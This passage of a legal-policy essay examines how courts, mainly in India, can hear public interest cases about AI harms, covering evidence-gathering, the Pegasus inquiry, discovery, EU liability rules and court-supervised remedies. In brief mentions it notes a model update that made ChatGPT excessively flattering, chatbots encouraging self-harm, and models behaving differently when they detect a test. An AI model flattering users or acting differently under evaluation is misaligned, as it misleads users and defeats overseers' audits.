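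Neither court has decided anything yet, but the contrast suggests that breadth alone does not make a petition fail. Judges appear more willing to listen when a broad request comes with an identifiable group of victims, a described mechanism and a law that already applies. Both explanations are therefore partly right, and they are connected, because the less of this a petitioner provides, the more any order looks like policymaking.

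The sample is also small and the judges overlap. Bagchi heard all four failed petitions and Chowdhury's, and the Chief Justice heard all but Bhasin's. Other judges might draw the line between law and policy elsewhere.

### Whether the petitions moved the government

The two deepfake petitions in the Delhi High Court are the most likely to have influenced regulation. The court gave directions to the ministry's committee in November 2024, and the ministry published draft rules on AI-generated content eleven months later. The final rules, which require platforms to label such content, took effect in February 2026. This timing is consistent with the litigation having helped bring about the rules.

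This does not prove that a petition led to the rules. The ministry had warned platforms about deepfakes in November 2023, after a fake video of the actor Rashmika Mandanna spread widely, and it might have written the rules anyway. Sah's petition is a less likely cause, since the draft rules were already out when the judges heard the case. Meta and Google used the draft to argue that the case should end.

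Goswami and Bhasin obtained only an instruction that officials consider their suggestions, and neither press account mentions a deadline. Both had written to the government before they sued, and the judges referred them back to those letters. If the government ignores the letters, either petitioner could return to court and ask for an order that it reply. A judge could easily grant that narrower request, but the government might still reject the suggestions.

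### Kenya's case against Meta

A Kenyan court has let a public interest case go ahead against Meta over the algorithm that selects and ranks posts on Facebook. The algorithm is not general-purpose AI, but the case raises several of the same legal questions.

Two Ethiopians, Abrham Meareg and Fisseha Tekle, filed the petition in December 2022 with the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan organisation. They allege that Facebook's algorithm promoted hateful posts during the 2020–2022 war in Ethiopia's Tigray region and that Meta failed to remove them. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) reports that posts in 2021 identified Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, as Tigrayan and accused him of links to the Tigray People's Liberation Front. Three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home and shot him dead. Tekle, who worked for Amnesty International,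 says that similar false accusations have made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The petitioners want an apology and, according to Scoop's *Addressing Hate Speech And Incitement*, a fund of about US$2 billion for victims.

Meta asked the court to strike out the petition, arguing that it was an American company with no employees in Kenya, that the events had happened in Ethiopia, and that Kenya's constitution did not apply abroad. It added that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to go to courts in California. As a fallback, it asked the judge to remove Meareg and the Katiba Institute, which would have left Tekle, who lives in Kenya, as the only petitioner. The petitioners replied that Article 22 of the constitution lets any person sue over a violation of rights, whatever their nationality, and lets an organisation sue in the public interest.

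In *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025), Justice Lawrence Mugambi of the High Court of Kenya refused both requests. He held that courts should strike out a case only if it is plainly hopeless, and here the two sides disagreed about important facts. He found that the court had jurisdiction because the petition concerned decisions by content moderators in Kenya that might have affected people's rights elsewhere. He did not analyse standing separately. He also certified that the case raised substantial questions of law, including how far platforms should answer for rights violations involving AI, and sent it to the Chief Justice to appoint at least three judges to hear it.

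The ruling's contrast with India is limited. Mugambi decided only that the case deserved a hearing, so a court could later reject every allegation without contradicting him. Meareg and Tekle also have serious injuries of their own, so the case does not test whether an outsider could sue over a harm that no particular person has suffered. They object to how Facebook's algorithm works in general, but they are asking judges to decide whether a company's past conduct broke the constitution, which is a more familiar task for a court than designing a licensing system.

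Jurisdiction could be a bigger obstacle in a case about a chatbot. Meta's contractor had moderated posts in Nairobi until March 2023, which gave the judge a link to Kenya. A developer that offers its model over the internet could make Meta's objections more convincingly, unless it had, for example, paid workers in Kenya to label its training data.

Even with that link, the court had still not heard the merits almost four years after the petitioners filed the case. Amnesty International's *Meta can be sued in Kenya for role in Ethiopia conflict* (2025) reports that Meta's lawyers asked for permission to appeal as soon as the judge ruled. The next hearing, on 12 November 2026, was to deal with Meta's opposition to new evidence that the petitioners wanted to add.

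## How a court can find out what an AI system did

A court that hears a case about AI has to work out what the system did, and the company or agency the petitioner is challenging usually holds most of the evidence. In PIL cases, Indian judges normally have to do this without a trial. The judges who told Goswami that they were not experts had a point, but courts have ways of investigating subjects they do not understand.

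### What the petitioner has to prove

Suppose an organisation petitions about the chatbot with 50 million users that causes 500 extra injuries a year. The organisation has to show that these injuries have become more common, that the chatbot contributed to them, which companies were responsible, and what those companies could have done to prevent the injuries.

Even the increase would be easy to miss. Hospitals do not normally record whether a patient has been talking to a chatbot, and no individual doctor would notice a national rise from 5,000 cases to 5,500. Some effects take years to appear. If children who rely on chatbots for company grow up to have fewer friends, researchers may not find out until the developer has replaced the model many times.

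To show that the chatbot contributed to the harm, the organisation would have to compare the chatbot's users with similar people who did not use it. This is harder for general-purpose AI than for a drug, which mostly affects the people who take it. People who avoid every chatbot are likely to be unusual in other ways, and they still read articles and messages that others wrote with chatbots. If the alleged harm is a loss of trust in information, there may be no unaffected group to compare with.

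Several companies may have contributed to the same conversation. A bank's assistant might combine one company's model, another's search tool and instructions written by the bank. The bank may also change suppliers without telling its customers. A distressed user may have talked to three chatbots in the same week.

AI companies keep changing their models. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, so someone who sued after that over a conversation with the April version could not repeat it there. Even an unchanged model may answer the same prompt differently, so a court needs a record of the original conversation, the model version and any hidden instructions from the deployer. The user may have saved the conversation, but only the companies have the rest.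 They may delete it, sometimes to protect users' privacy.

The last step is to identify a precaution that would have worked. The developer may reply that a more cautious chatbot would have refused to help many people with harmless questions. The best evidence is likely to come from the developer's own tests. Metcalf and colleagues point out that developers write most of the documentation themselves, so they can choose which consequences to record. They compare this with tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and paid for skewed research. Outsiders can test a public chatbot, but they cannot test the safer versions that a developer considered and rejected.

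### Commissioners, committees and amici

Affidavits are enough when the two sides agree on most of the facts, but when they don't, Indian judges can appoint someone to investigate. In *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India*, a case from the early 1980s about bonded labour in stone quarries near Delhi, the Supreme Court sent two lawyers to interview the workers and later asked an academic to investigate further. The other side objected that nobody had cross-examined the people whose statements were in the reports.

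The Court rejected the objection. According to a summary on the website Legal Vidhiya, a commissioner's report is *prima facie* evidence, which means judges can rely on it unless someone gives them a reason not to. The parties can dispute the report in affidavits, and the judges then decide how much weight to give it.

A commissioner could help in a case about government software. If a state's system had cut off families' food rations, the commissioner could visit the ration office, talk to the families and find out whether staff could correct mistakes. A complaint about how a model works would need an expert committee, which could test the model and ask the developer for records. An amicus curiae could collect accounts from users and point out weaknesses in both sides' evidence.

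The government also has a duty to help the court. In its order on the Pegasus spyware, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier ruling that the State should not act like an opponent when people seek to protect their fundamental rights. The government must generally give the judges and the petitioners the relevant facts it holds. If it wants to keep something secret for national security reasons, it has to justify this in an affidavit. A private AI developer has no equivalent duty, so a petitioner who needs its records would have to persuade the judges to order the developer to produce them.

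### The Pegasus investigation

Pegasus is a program that can secretly take over a phone, read its messages, and switch on its microphone and camera. NSO Group, the Israeli company that makes it, says it sells Pegasus only to governments. The Pegasus case shows how an Indian court investigates secret software when the government and a foreign company hold the records, although Pegasus is not general-purpose AI.

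In July 2021 a group of news organisations reported on a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers that NSO's clients had allegedly chosen as possible targets. Nearly 300 belonged to Indians, including journalists, politicians and court staff. Some petitioners told India's Supreme Court that Pegasus had infected their own phones, while others sued in the public interest. The government filed a short affidavit that denied all the allegations in general terms. It refused to give details, citing national security, and offered to appoint its own committee.

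In *Manohar Lal Sharma versus Union of India and Ors* (27 October 2021), the Supreme Court of India set up an independent inquiry because it thought a government should not choose the people who investigate it. The court also reasoned that judges hearing a writ petition have limited means of settling disputed facts, and the parties disagreed about whether anyone had used the Pegasus spyware on Indian citizens.

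| Member | Role | Background |
|---|---|---|
| R.V. Raveendran | Overseeing judge | Retired Supreme Court judge |
| Alok Joshi | Assistant to the judge | Former head of India's foreign intelligence agency |
| Sundeep Oberoi | Assistant to the judge | Cyber security expert and chair of an international software standards committee |
| Naveen Kumar Chaudhary | Technical committee | Professor of cyber security and digital forensics |
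| Prabaharan P. | Technical committee | Engineering professor who studies malware |
| Ashwin Anil Gumaste | Technical committee | Computer science professor at the Indian Institute of Technology, Bombay |

The Court asked them to find out whether anyone had used Pegasus on Indians' phones, who the victims were, whether any Indian government body had bought it, and what law had authorised its use. They could take statements from anyone and call for the records of any authority. The Court also asked them to recommend changes to surveillance law.

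In an interview with the press freedom group CPJ (2021), the lawyer Apar Gupta was hopeful about the inquiry and praised its broad instructions, but he thought the committee should have included people from civil society or digital rights experts who understood Pegasus. The Court had included a former intelligence chief, who would know how such agencies work but came from the part of government under suspicion.

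Thirteen alleged victims and experts gave evidence between December 2021 and February 2022, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Pegasus Spyware Probe*. The committee also wrote to people outside India. Amnesty International (2022), whose technical staff had found traces of Pegasus on some of the phones, answered the committee's questions within eight days and offered to explain its methods in a video call.

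The inquiry reported in July 2022. On 25 August Chief Justice N.V. Ramana opened the sealed reports in court and read parts aloud. According to The Wire (2022), the committee had examined 29 phones and found malware on five, but could not confirm that it was Pegasus. Ramana added that the government had not cooperated. Raveendran had recommended stronger privacy protection and changes to surveillance law.

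Some coverage made this finding sound clearer than it was. Roy's *No Pegasus spyware found in 29 mobile phones* says the committee concluded that the spyware was not there, but it quotes the judges as saying only that the malware "cannot be said to be Pegasus". Spyware can also remove its traces. The phones came from people who suspected an infection, so the sample could not show how many Indians had been targets. Official records mattered far more than the phones for determining whether the government had bought Pegasus.

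Very little else became public. Ramana said in court that Raveendran's report would go on the Court's website and that the technical report would follow with some details removed. But the written order that night resealed both reports. Kapil Sibal, a lawyer for one of the petitioners, asked that the people who had handed in their phones be given a redacted copy, so that they could at least learn which malware the experts had found.

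The reports were still sealed in April 2025. Justice Surya Kant, now Chief Justice, suggested that people who had handed over a phone could ask the Court whether it was infected and get a "yes or no answer", according to Supreme Court Observer. The judges refused to let the report become a document "for discussion on the streets", Business Standard reports. A journalist given a one-word answer would not learn how the experts had reached it, who was responsible, or why Amnesty's tests had found Pegasus on some Indian phones when the committee's had not. Amnesty and the committee may have examined different phones or required different levels of proof, but outsiders cannot tell which.

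The investigation therefore established some facts about 29 phones but did not answer the main question. The committee had the expertise and legal power it needed, but the Court did not force the government to hand over its records. An AI developer that refused to give a committee its safety tests could also leave an investigation incomplete, unless the judges enforced the request or held the refusal against the developer. Indian evidence law already allows a court to presume that evidence someone withholds would have hurt their case.

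### Experts whom nobody can question

Cross-examination lets a lawyer ask a witness how they know something, what they left out and who is paying them. In the quarry case, the Supreme Court thought cross-examination would make the process too adversarial. That concern was reasonable, because only the quarry owners could afford good lawyers, and some labourers might have been afraid to repeat in court what they had told a visitor.

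This reasoning is weaker for expert reports on AI. A commissioner who visits a quarry mostly describes conditions that the owner can also see and dispute. An expert who estimates how many injuries a chatbot caused has to decide which users to compare, which cases to exclude and how to treat missing data, and each decision could change the estimate. The developer could afford to challenge these decisions in affidavits, but a small organisation might have no one able to do so. Judges without technical training may also accept a confident report because they cannot see its flaws.

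A court could answer most of this objection without a full trial. It could ask both sides to comment on the committee's questions and membership before the work begins, and require members to declare any payments from AI companies. It could then send the parties a draft, with the data and code behind it, and have the committee answer their criticisms in writing. If an important disagreement remained, the judges could let lawyers question the experts about that point. Hearing the petitioner's expert and the developer's expert together would often show the judges whether the two experts disagreed about the facts or only about what to conclude from them.

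Secrecy is the harder problem, because both sides need to see a report before they can criticise it. Mohananey explains in *Sealed cover justice* that the Supreme Court's rules let it withhold confidential documents but give no detailed test for when it should. In 2023 the Court restricted the practice in a case about the news channel MediaOne. The government had refused the channel a security clearance, and a High Court had upheld the refusal based on documents the channel was not allowed to see. The Supreme Court held that judges should first consider less drastic options, such as removing the sensitive parts or providing a summary.

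These options suit AI cases well. A developer may have good reasons to hide instructions for disabling a model's safeguards, but it could still disclose how often the safeguards failed. For trade secrets, a court could let the petitioner's lawyers and one independent expert read the full report on condition that they keep it confidential. The petitioner would not see everything, but someone on their side could look for mistakes.

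### Discovery in the United States

American civil courts leave much of the investigation to the parties. Before the trial, in a process called discovery, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, send it written questions and examine witnesses under oath. The requests must be proportionate to the case. If a party disobeys a court order, the judge can penalise it, for example by treating a disputed fact as proved.

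Discovery can reach private logs that a PIL petitioner would struggle to get. In a copyright case brought by *The New York Times* and other news organisations, a judge ordered OpenAI in November 2025 to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with users' identities removed. OpenAI objected that this would invade its users' privacy, but a second judge upheld the order in January 2026. With a sample that large, an expert could count how often a chatbot gave a certain kind of answer, instead of relying on a few conversations saved by angry users.

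The American courts also learned things about Pegasus that the Indian inquiry did not make public. WhatsApp sued NSO in California over attacks on about 1,400 of its users. NSO failed to produce the program's code in the form the judge required, and she penalised it for this when she held it liable in December 2024. An exhibit listed 100 targets in India, though this did not prove that India's government was the customer. Sibal cited the American judgment when he asked India's Supreme Court to release its own report.

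Discovery has serious limits too. It is expensive, and a company can hand over more documents than a small organisation can review. Judges often allow companies to keep the documents they produce confidential, so the public may learn little if the case settles. Most importantly for diffuse harm, a claimant normally gets discovery only after showing standing and alleging enough facts to make the claim plausible. A voter who believes that AI distorted an election would probably lose before seeing any of the company's documents.

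Indian civil procedure has a milder version of discovery, in which one side sends the other written questions called interrogatories. Petitioners in public interest litigation rarely use them, but in November 2026 the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi and ten others asked the Supreme Court to let them put 48 questions to the Election Commission about its revision of the voter rolls. Jain (2026) reports in *Did Election Commissioners Approve ECI's Affidavit?* that they asked because the Commission had told the Court its members were unanimous without producing the records behind that claim. The judges will hear the Commission's objections on 9 December, according to Roy in *Rahul Gandhi's plea to serve 48 interrogatories on ECI*. If they allow the questions, a petitioner in an AI case could ask to question a ministry in the same way, perhaps about which model it uses and when it last checked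 for errors.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has chosen to require disclosure in a narrower set of cases and to relax some of the rules on proof. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put its revised Product Liability Directive into national law. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they were not careless. It covers products that go on sale after that date. (A separate AI Liability Directive would have dealt with claims based on fault, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.)

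A claimant who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court must presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume this if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

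Once a claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the harm if defects of that kind typically cause such harm. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may only have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

These rules would help a family that has a transcript of a chatbot encouraging someone to hurt themselves. They would be less helpful to a person who knows only that they used the chatbot and were later injured. The presumption about typical harm might help that person, but the developer could cite the figures from the earlier example, in which the chance that the chatbot had caused any given injury was only 9 percent.

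The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. It does not cover discrimination, a distorted election or a decline in public trust, so claimants cannot use its disclosure rules for most diffuse harms.

A claimant can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a claim that requires less proof. In 2020 a Dutch court ruled against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data to flag people who might be committing welfare fraud. The government had refused to reveal how the system assessed risk. The court held that the law authorizing SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody could check how the system worked. The claimants did not have to show that the system had wrongly accused anyone. This approach works best against governments, which have to justify interfering with people's rights.

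### Showing that 500 extra injuries exist

A petitioner who only wants the developer to change the product may be able to rely on statistics showing about 500 extra injuries.

With 50 million users, the main difficulty is finding out how many injuries are normal for these particular users, rather than ruling out chance. If 5,000 injuries a year is normal, random variation would rarely move the total by more than about 140, so 5,500 would need an explanation. But if these users' rate without the chatbot would have been 11 in 100,000 instead of 10, the chatbot caused none of the injuries.

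Researchers could estimate the normal rate by using the chatbot's launch dates. Suppose the developer launched it in half of a country's regions in January and in the other half in July, and each half contained 25 million of its eventual users. From January to June, about 1,375 injuries would occur among the people who had the chatbot and 1,250 among those still waiting for it. If the chatbot had no effect, chance would produce a gap that large only about 1.5 percent of the time.

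In practice, the researchers would probably have hospital records for everyone in those regions but no list of users. If only a quarter of the residents used the chatbot, the same 125 extra injuries would be among about 10,000 injuries, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five.

The comparison could also mislead researchers if the developer launched first in big cities, where injuries were already rising, or if a rival launched its own chatbot in the same month. News reports about the danger could lead doctors to ask about chatbots and record cases they would previously have missed. To check for these problems, researchers could see whether injuries in the two groups of regions had followed the same trend before January, and whether unrelated injuries, such as broken wrists, rose as well.

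An experiment gives better evidence because it assigns people at random. Developers routinely show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, but they usually measure whether people keep using the product, not whether anyone gets hurt. Detecting rare injuries also requires very large experiments, as the table shows. Researchers usually want a difference to be about twice the typical random variation before they rule out chance.

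| People in each group, followed for a year | Injuries without the chatbot | Injuries with it | Difference | Typical random variation in the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 million | 100 | 110 | 10 | 14 |
| 25 million | 2,500 | 2,750 | 250 | 72 |

An experiment would need about 16 million people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect. Only the developer could run one that large, and no court should order it to expose people at random to a product the court suspects is dangerous. But a court could order the developer to add a safeguard for half of its users a few months before the rest. This would show whether the safeguard worked, although the effect would be small and the developer would still need a way to learn about injuries.

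Smaller experiments can measure more common effects, such as loneliness. In November 2025, court filings by American school districts revealed an internal Meta study from 2020, in which people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta said it had ended the study because the method was flawed. The participants knew they had given up Facebook, and what they had heard about social media may have affected their answers. Still, the school districts learned of the study only because discovery gave them access to Meta's documents.

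An auditor could send the chatbot thousands of scripted messages from imaginary users in distress and count the dangerous replies. This costs little, and outsiders can do it without the developer's permission. The results would show how often the chatbot behaves badly, but not how many real people follow its advice. Some models also behave differently when they detect a test.

Audits are more conclusive for government decisions, because someone can check each decision against the right answer. Fraser and Stardust mention MiDAS, an automated system meant to detect benefit overpayments. Michigan officials reviewed about 22,000 of its fraud findings and decided that 93 percent were wrong, without needing to compare Michigan with a state that did not have the software.

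### The minimum evidence for a petition

In the Pegasus order, the Supreme Court criticised people who file "half-baked petitions" based on a few newspaper reports and leave the judges to establish even basic facts. It accepted that journalists may be the first to uncover a problem, but it wanted petitioners to investigate further. It took the Pegasus case more seriously after alleged victims filed their own petitions and others added expert affidavits and reports from Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto.

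A petition about a chatbot should therefore include at least the following:

- Sworn statements from some of the people affected, with complete copies of their conversations. Selected screenshots are easy to dismiss.
- The name of the product, the dates on which people used it and, if possible, the version of the model.
- An affidavit from an independent expert who has tested the chatbot repeatedly and recorded how often the problem occurred, including the tests in which it did not.
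- An estimate of how many people are affected, compared with what would have happened otherwise, and an honest account of what could be wrong with the estimate.
- A precaution that another company already uses or that someone has tested.
- The law that a public authority has failed to enforce, and its reply to the petitioner's complaint.
- A short list of the records that would settle the remaining questions, who holds them and how the court could protect any secrets in them.

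The petitioner should also ask the court early on to order the companies to preserve those records, because a committee appointed a year later cannot examine deleted logs.

Courts should expect less from people who have no way of getting such evidence. A labourer whose food rations have stopped cannot be expected to know which software the government uses, let alone test it. A ration card, the date of the last delivery and a sworn statement should be enough for a judge to send a commissioner to the ration office.

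## What courts can order and supervise

A petitioner who has proved a harm still has to ask for an order that a court can write and supervise. A court needs almost no technical knowledge to order a regulator to answer a complaint by a certain date, but it needs a great deal to order a developer to remove one of its model's abilities. The second order would also affect many people who never appear in court.

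### Fuller on problems with many centres

In *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978), the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued that a court differs from other decision-makers because the people affected can present evidence and reasoned arguments to the judge. He thought a problem was unsuitable for a court if they could not do this meaningfully, as with "polycentric", or many-centred, problems, in which changing one part shifts all the others.

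One of Fuller's examples is a collection of paintings that a wealthy woman left to two museums "in equal shares". A museum that gets the Renoir may want the Cézanne less, so the museums cannot sensibly argue about one painting at a time. Another example is a court that sets prices. A higher price for aluminium would change the demand for many kinds of steel, plastic and wood. A rise of three cents would affect different people from a rise of five cents, so the judge could not tell whom to hear without knowing the decision in advance. Fuller compared this to a spider web, where a pull on one strand changes the tension everywhere, and a pull twice as hard may snap a strand and produce a different pattern.

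An order restricting one capability of a general-purpose model could create other risks. Suppose parents ask a court to stop a model from discussing medicine doses because it has given dangerous information to distressed teenagers. Nurses who use the model to check prescriptions would lose a safeguard. A pharmacy's translation tool that runs on the same model might refuse to translate leaflets. Some teenagers would switch to a less careful chatbot.

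The court could narrow the order to users who seem distressed. That would spare the nurses, but the developer would have to monitor every user's state of mind, and privacy groups would have good reason to object. An order covering only children might require adults to prove their age. Each version would affect different people, as in the aluminium example.

Fuller accepted that almost every case has some polycentric elements and that the question is how many. Suppose someone injured at a railway crossing wins a ruling that the railway should have built an underpass there. If the other crossings on the line are no different, the railway may have to build underpasses at all of them, and accidents during construction could kill more people than the underpasses save.

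The claimant in the railway example has a personal injury, so a standing rule that only injured people may sue would not keep polycentric problems out of court. One user who won damages over a chatbot's advice could cause the developer to change the model for everybody. The developer would at least choose that change itself, whereas a judge who ordered a particular restriction would make the choice for it.

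### Judges who manage instead of deciding once

Abram Chayes, another Harvard law professor, read Fuller's argument in manuscript and answered it before it was published. In *The Role of the Judge in Public Law Litigation*, Chayes (1976) pointed out that American federal judges were already handling such problems in cases about segregated schools, prisons and mental hospitals. Judges in these cases issued decrees governing how an institution would behave in future, rather than awarding payment for a past wrong, and stayed involved while the institution carried them out.

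Judges typically asked one or both sides to draft these decrees. The two sides had a reason to bargain, because each risked a worse result if the judge had to decide. Outside experts or a court-appointed official, called a master, could suggest solutions and mediate. If the decree caused problems later, the parties went back to the judge.

This partly answers Fuller, who thought that only management and agreement could solve highly polycentric problems. The judges Chayes described used both. Chayes also thought courts had some advantages over other institutions, because a judge has to respond to a complaint that a ministry could ignore, and can try a solution in one place and adjust it.

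However, judges did not necessarily manage institutions well. Chayes described the results of school desegregation as mixed and expected some attempts to manage state institutions to fail. He conceded that a court has little basis for deciding whether public money would do more good elsewhere. Negotiation also protects only the people who take part. The parents and the developer in the medicines case might agree on a restriction that suits them but harms the nurses. Chayes saw this problem and doubted that sending the same parties back to negotiate would solve it.

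Higher courts may also overturn a judge's order. In Philadelphia, a federal judge told city officials to draft a better procedure for complaints about police misconduct. The police department negotiated one with the claimants, and the procedure was already in effect when the US Supreme Court overturned the judge's order in 1976, partly because the order interfered with how the city ran its police.

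Sabel and Simon (2004), in *Destabilization Rights*, give the judge a more limited job. They argue that people have a right to unsettle an institution when it has systematically failed to meet its legal obligations and ordinary politics has failed to correct it. Once a court finds that the institution is breaking the law, its managers cannot continue as before and must work out a plan with the people affected, set goals and publish the results. The judge checks whether they do this but does not need to know the best way to run a school or a prison.

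*Courts As Institutional Reformers* (2017) reports that American courts have shifted from decrees with detailed instructions to "framework" decrees, which require institutions to consult those affected and make their performance visible. It compares this with bankruptcy, where a court supervises the reorganisation of a failing company.

The approach would suit a state food department whose software keeps wrongly cutting off families' rations. A court could order the department to publish a monthly count of wrongful cut-offs and to agree on a plan with the families' representatives, without deciding whether the department should repair or scrap the software.

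Sabel and Simon's approach suits a private AI developer less well because it starts from an obligation that an institution has failed to meet, and legislators have not yet created one for many diffuse AI harms. It is also hard to argue that politics has failed when a government is still drafting its rules. The case for court intervention would be stronger if those rules came into force and officials then ignored them for years.

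### Continuing mandamus and the Godavarman forest case

Indian judges can manage a case through continuing mandamus. The court gives an order, asks for a report, gives another order in response, and repeats this for as long as it thinks necessary, whereas an ordinary mandamus ends the case.

The best-known example began in 1995, when T.N. Godavarman Thirumulpad petitioned India's Supreme Court about tree felling in the Nilgiri hills, on land that had once belonged to his family. Supreme Court Observer's *T.N. Godavarman* describes how the case grew beyond this area.

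The Court issued its decisive order in December 1996. A 1980 law required the central government's approval before anyone used forest land for another purpose, but officials had applied it mainly to land the government had formally listed as forest. The Court held that the law covered any land that met the dictionary meaning of "forest", whoever owned it. The order applied throughout India, so a dispute about one range of hills became a case about the whole country's forests.

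To check what was happening on the ground, the judges set up the Central Empowered Committee in 2002, an expert body that investigates and reports to them. Officials, companies and residents filed interlocutory applications, which are requests made within an existing case, to seek permission for something or report a breach. The Court ruled on these, gave new directions and could punish disobedience as contempt. Over the years it supervised wildlife reserves, mining and other uses of forest land, and the money that developers pay to replace lost trees.

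The government and Parliament eventually took over parts of this system. The committee now has a basis in environmental law, and a 2016 statute replaced the Court's temporary arrangements for the tree-planting money.

Keeping a case open helps mainly because officials cannot satisfy the court with a promise. The judges can also correct an order that works badly, which helps with a polycentric problem. Some of the resulting protection has lasted. In 2025 the Court told every state to find reserved forest land that officials had illegally handed over for other uses and return it to the forest departments. In August 2026 the judges rejected an affected housing society's last attempt to overturn the ruling, according to Hindustan Times' *Supreme Court refuses to roll back directions on illegally diverted forest land* (2026). These orders are evidence of the Court's persistence, but they do not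 show how much more forest India has because of them.

Godavarman died about 20 years after he filed the petition, with his original complaint unresolved. By April 2026 more than 800 applications were pending in the case, many of them for almost 25 years. One, for permission to run a night safari in a tiger reserve in the Aravalli hills, is an example of Fuller's spider web. Before deciding it, the judges would have to settle where the Aravallis begin, how wide the reserve's buffer zone should be and what to make of an expert report.

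Small disputes also reach India's Supreme Court. In an order of 12 February 2026, the court dealt with applications from small farmers in one district of Himachal Pradesh about permission to cut down trees.

Court orders can affect people whom the judges did not hear at first. In May 2026, in a case linked to Godavarman's, the Court ordered evictions and forest restoration in part of Tamil Nadu and told the Central Empowered Committee to monitor progress. *A John Kennedy vs State Of Tamil Nadu* (2026) records later applications about people who lived or farmed there and might have rights under a 2006 law protecting forest communities. The judges were still hearing the matter in November.

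Ending such a case is difficult too. In April 2026 the Court asked the lawyers behind each pending application to explain in an online questionnaire, among other things, why a High Court or the National Green Tribunal, a specialist environmental court, could not deal with the application. If they did not reply by 31 May, the Court would presume the application no longer mattered and dismiss it.

The Court had already closed M.C. Mehta's 1985 petition about illegal factories and land use in Delhi, which had 433 pending applications. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India and Others* (2026), Chief Justice Surya Kant sent the land-use disputes to the Delhi High Court, opened two new cases for other issues, and kept all the earlier orders in force. Supreme Court Observer warns that the new cases could fill up with applications in the same way. The Court also continues to supervise other cases. In August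 2026 it was still receiving reports from an oversight committee about pollution in the Jojari river, in a case it had opened in 2025.

### The Supreme Court's backlog

Supervising an order takes judges' time away from other cases, and the Supreme Court has many waiting. It had 95,936 pending cases on 28 July 2026, as Thyagarajan reports in *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years*. More than 10,000 were over ten years old, and Godavarman's case is one of only 26 that have lasted more than 30 years.

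The Court's backlog is still growing. In 2025 it received 75,410 new matters and disposed of 65,615 (PRS Legislative Research, *Supreme Court (Number of Judges) Amendment Bill, 2026*, 2026). In November 2026 Justice M.M. Sundresh said that filings had more than doubled since the Covid-19 pandemic (Choudhury, *Filing of cases has doubled in Supreme Court after COVID*).

Parliament responded by increasing the number of judges from 34 to 38, including the Chief Justice. Bar and Bench's *President gives assent to law increasing number of Supreme Court judges* notes that there were three vacancies at the time. Even with every post filled, four more judges may not be enough. At the 2025 rate per post, 38 judges would dispose of about 73,300 cases a year, roughly 2,000 fewer than the Court received in 2025.

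The number of cases also understates the work, because Godavarman counts as one case despite its 800 applications. Spending only ten minutes on each application would take the judges about 133 hours, or roughly 30 full days in court. A case about AI in government could grow just as large, because almost every ministry might use AI and every supplier might want an exception.

The Supreme Court could send AI cases to the High Courts, but they are no less busy. Together they had about 6.4 million pending cases in July 2026, and nearly 300 of their judges' posts were vacant in November (Mohanty, 2026, *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India*). An order that the court can check quickly is therefore more useful than an ambitious one that nobody has time to supervise.

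### Five possible AI orders, from easiest to hardest

The table ranks five orders by how much they would demand of an Indian court. The ranking is a judgment, and a badly written order could be harder to supervise than its rank suggests.

| Order | What the court must know | Who would comply | How someone would detect a breach | Reach over a foreign developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set a deadline for a regulator to decide | Whether the law requires a decision, and how long one should take | The regulator | The date passes without a decision | Only through what the regulator decides |
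| Disclose which AI systems are in use | Which systems matter and which offices may have them | Government departments | A missing list is obvious, but a missing entry is not | Only as a supplier named on the list |
| Require an impact assessment | What legal duty supports it and what it should cover | The department using the system | Anyone can see if it is missing, but judging its quality may take an expert | Through the department's contract |
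| Issue interim binding rules | What a whole industry can do, and at what cost | Every company or user covered | Complaints and inspections | Partial, if the developer has staff, assets or customers in India |
| Restrict a model directly | How the model works and who would lose from the restriction | The developer | Repeated expert tests | Weak, unless the developer cooperates or the government blocks the service |

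A deadline is the easiest thing for a court to order and supervise because the judges do not have to form any view about AI. The Supreme Court could have set one when it referred the AI petitioners Goswami and Bhasin to the government. If the regulator also had to give reasons for its decision, a petitioner could challenge those reasons.

A court that orders disclosure must decide what belongs on the list. Officials may use a chatbot to summarise files without their department buying one, and a list of every such use would be long and unhelpful. The court could limit the list to systems that influence decisions about particular people, such as who receives rations or whom the police investigate. To discourage omissions, it could require a senior official in each department to check the list against purchase records and swear that it is complete. That official could then be punished personally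 for a false statement.

An impact assessment is harder to supervise because a department can comply by producing a long document with no useful content. Judges can still check whether the department consulted the people affected, tested the system on cases like theirs and answered the main objections. The department may need information that only a foreign developer has. It could require test results as a condition of buying the model, though a small state agency would have less bargaining power than a national ministry.

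Interim rules, such as the *Vishaka* guidelines, bind people who were not parties to the case. The Supreme Court still makes such rules when it feels confident about the subject. In *Harshita Grover v. Union of India* (2026), SCC Online reports, the court responded to complaints about misleading clips by temporarily banning people from posting recordings of court hearings on social media or other digital platforms without official permission, but exempted reporting by recognised news outlets. The same three judges had turned Goswami away. They knew much more about court hearings than about high-risk AI, but their order also applied to a vast number of users and to foreign platforms.

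A complaints procedure for chatbot users, modelled on *Vishaka*, would be a rule of this kind. The judges would have to decide whether small companies could afford to run one and who would inspect their records.

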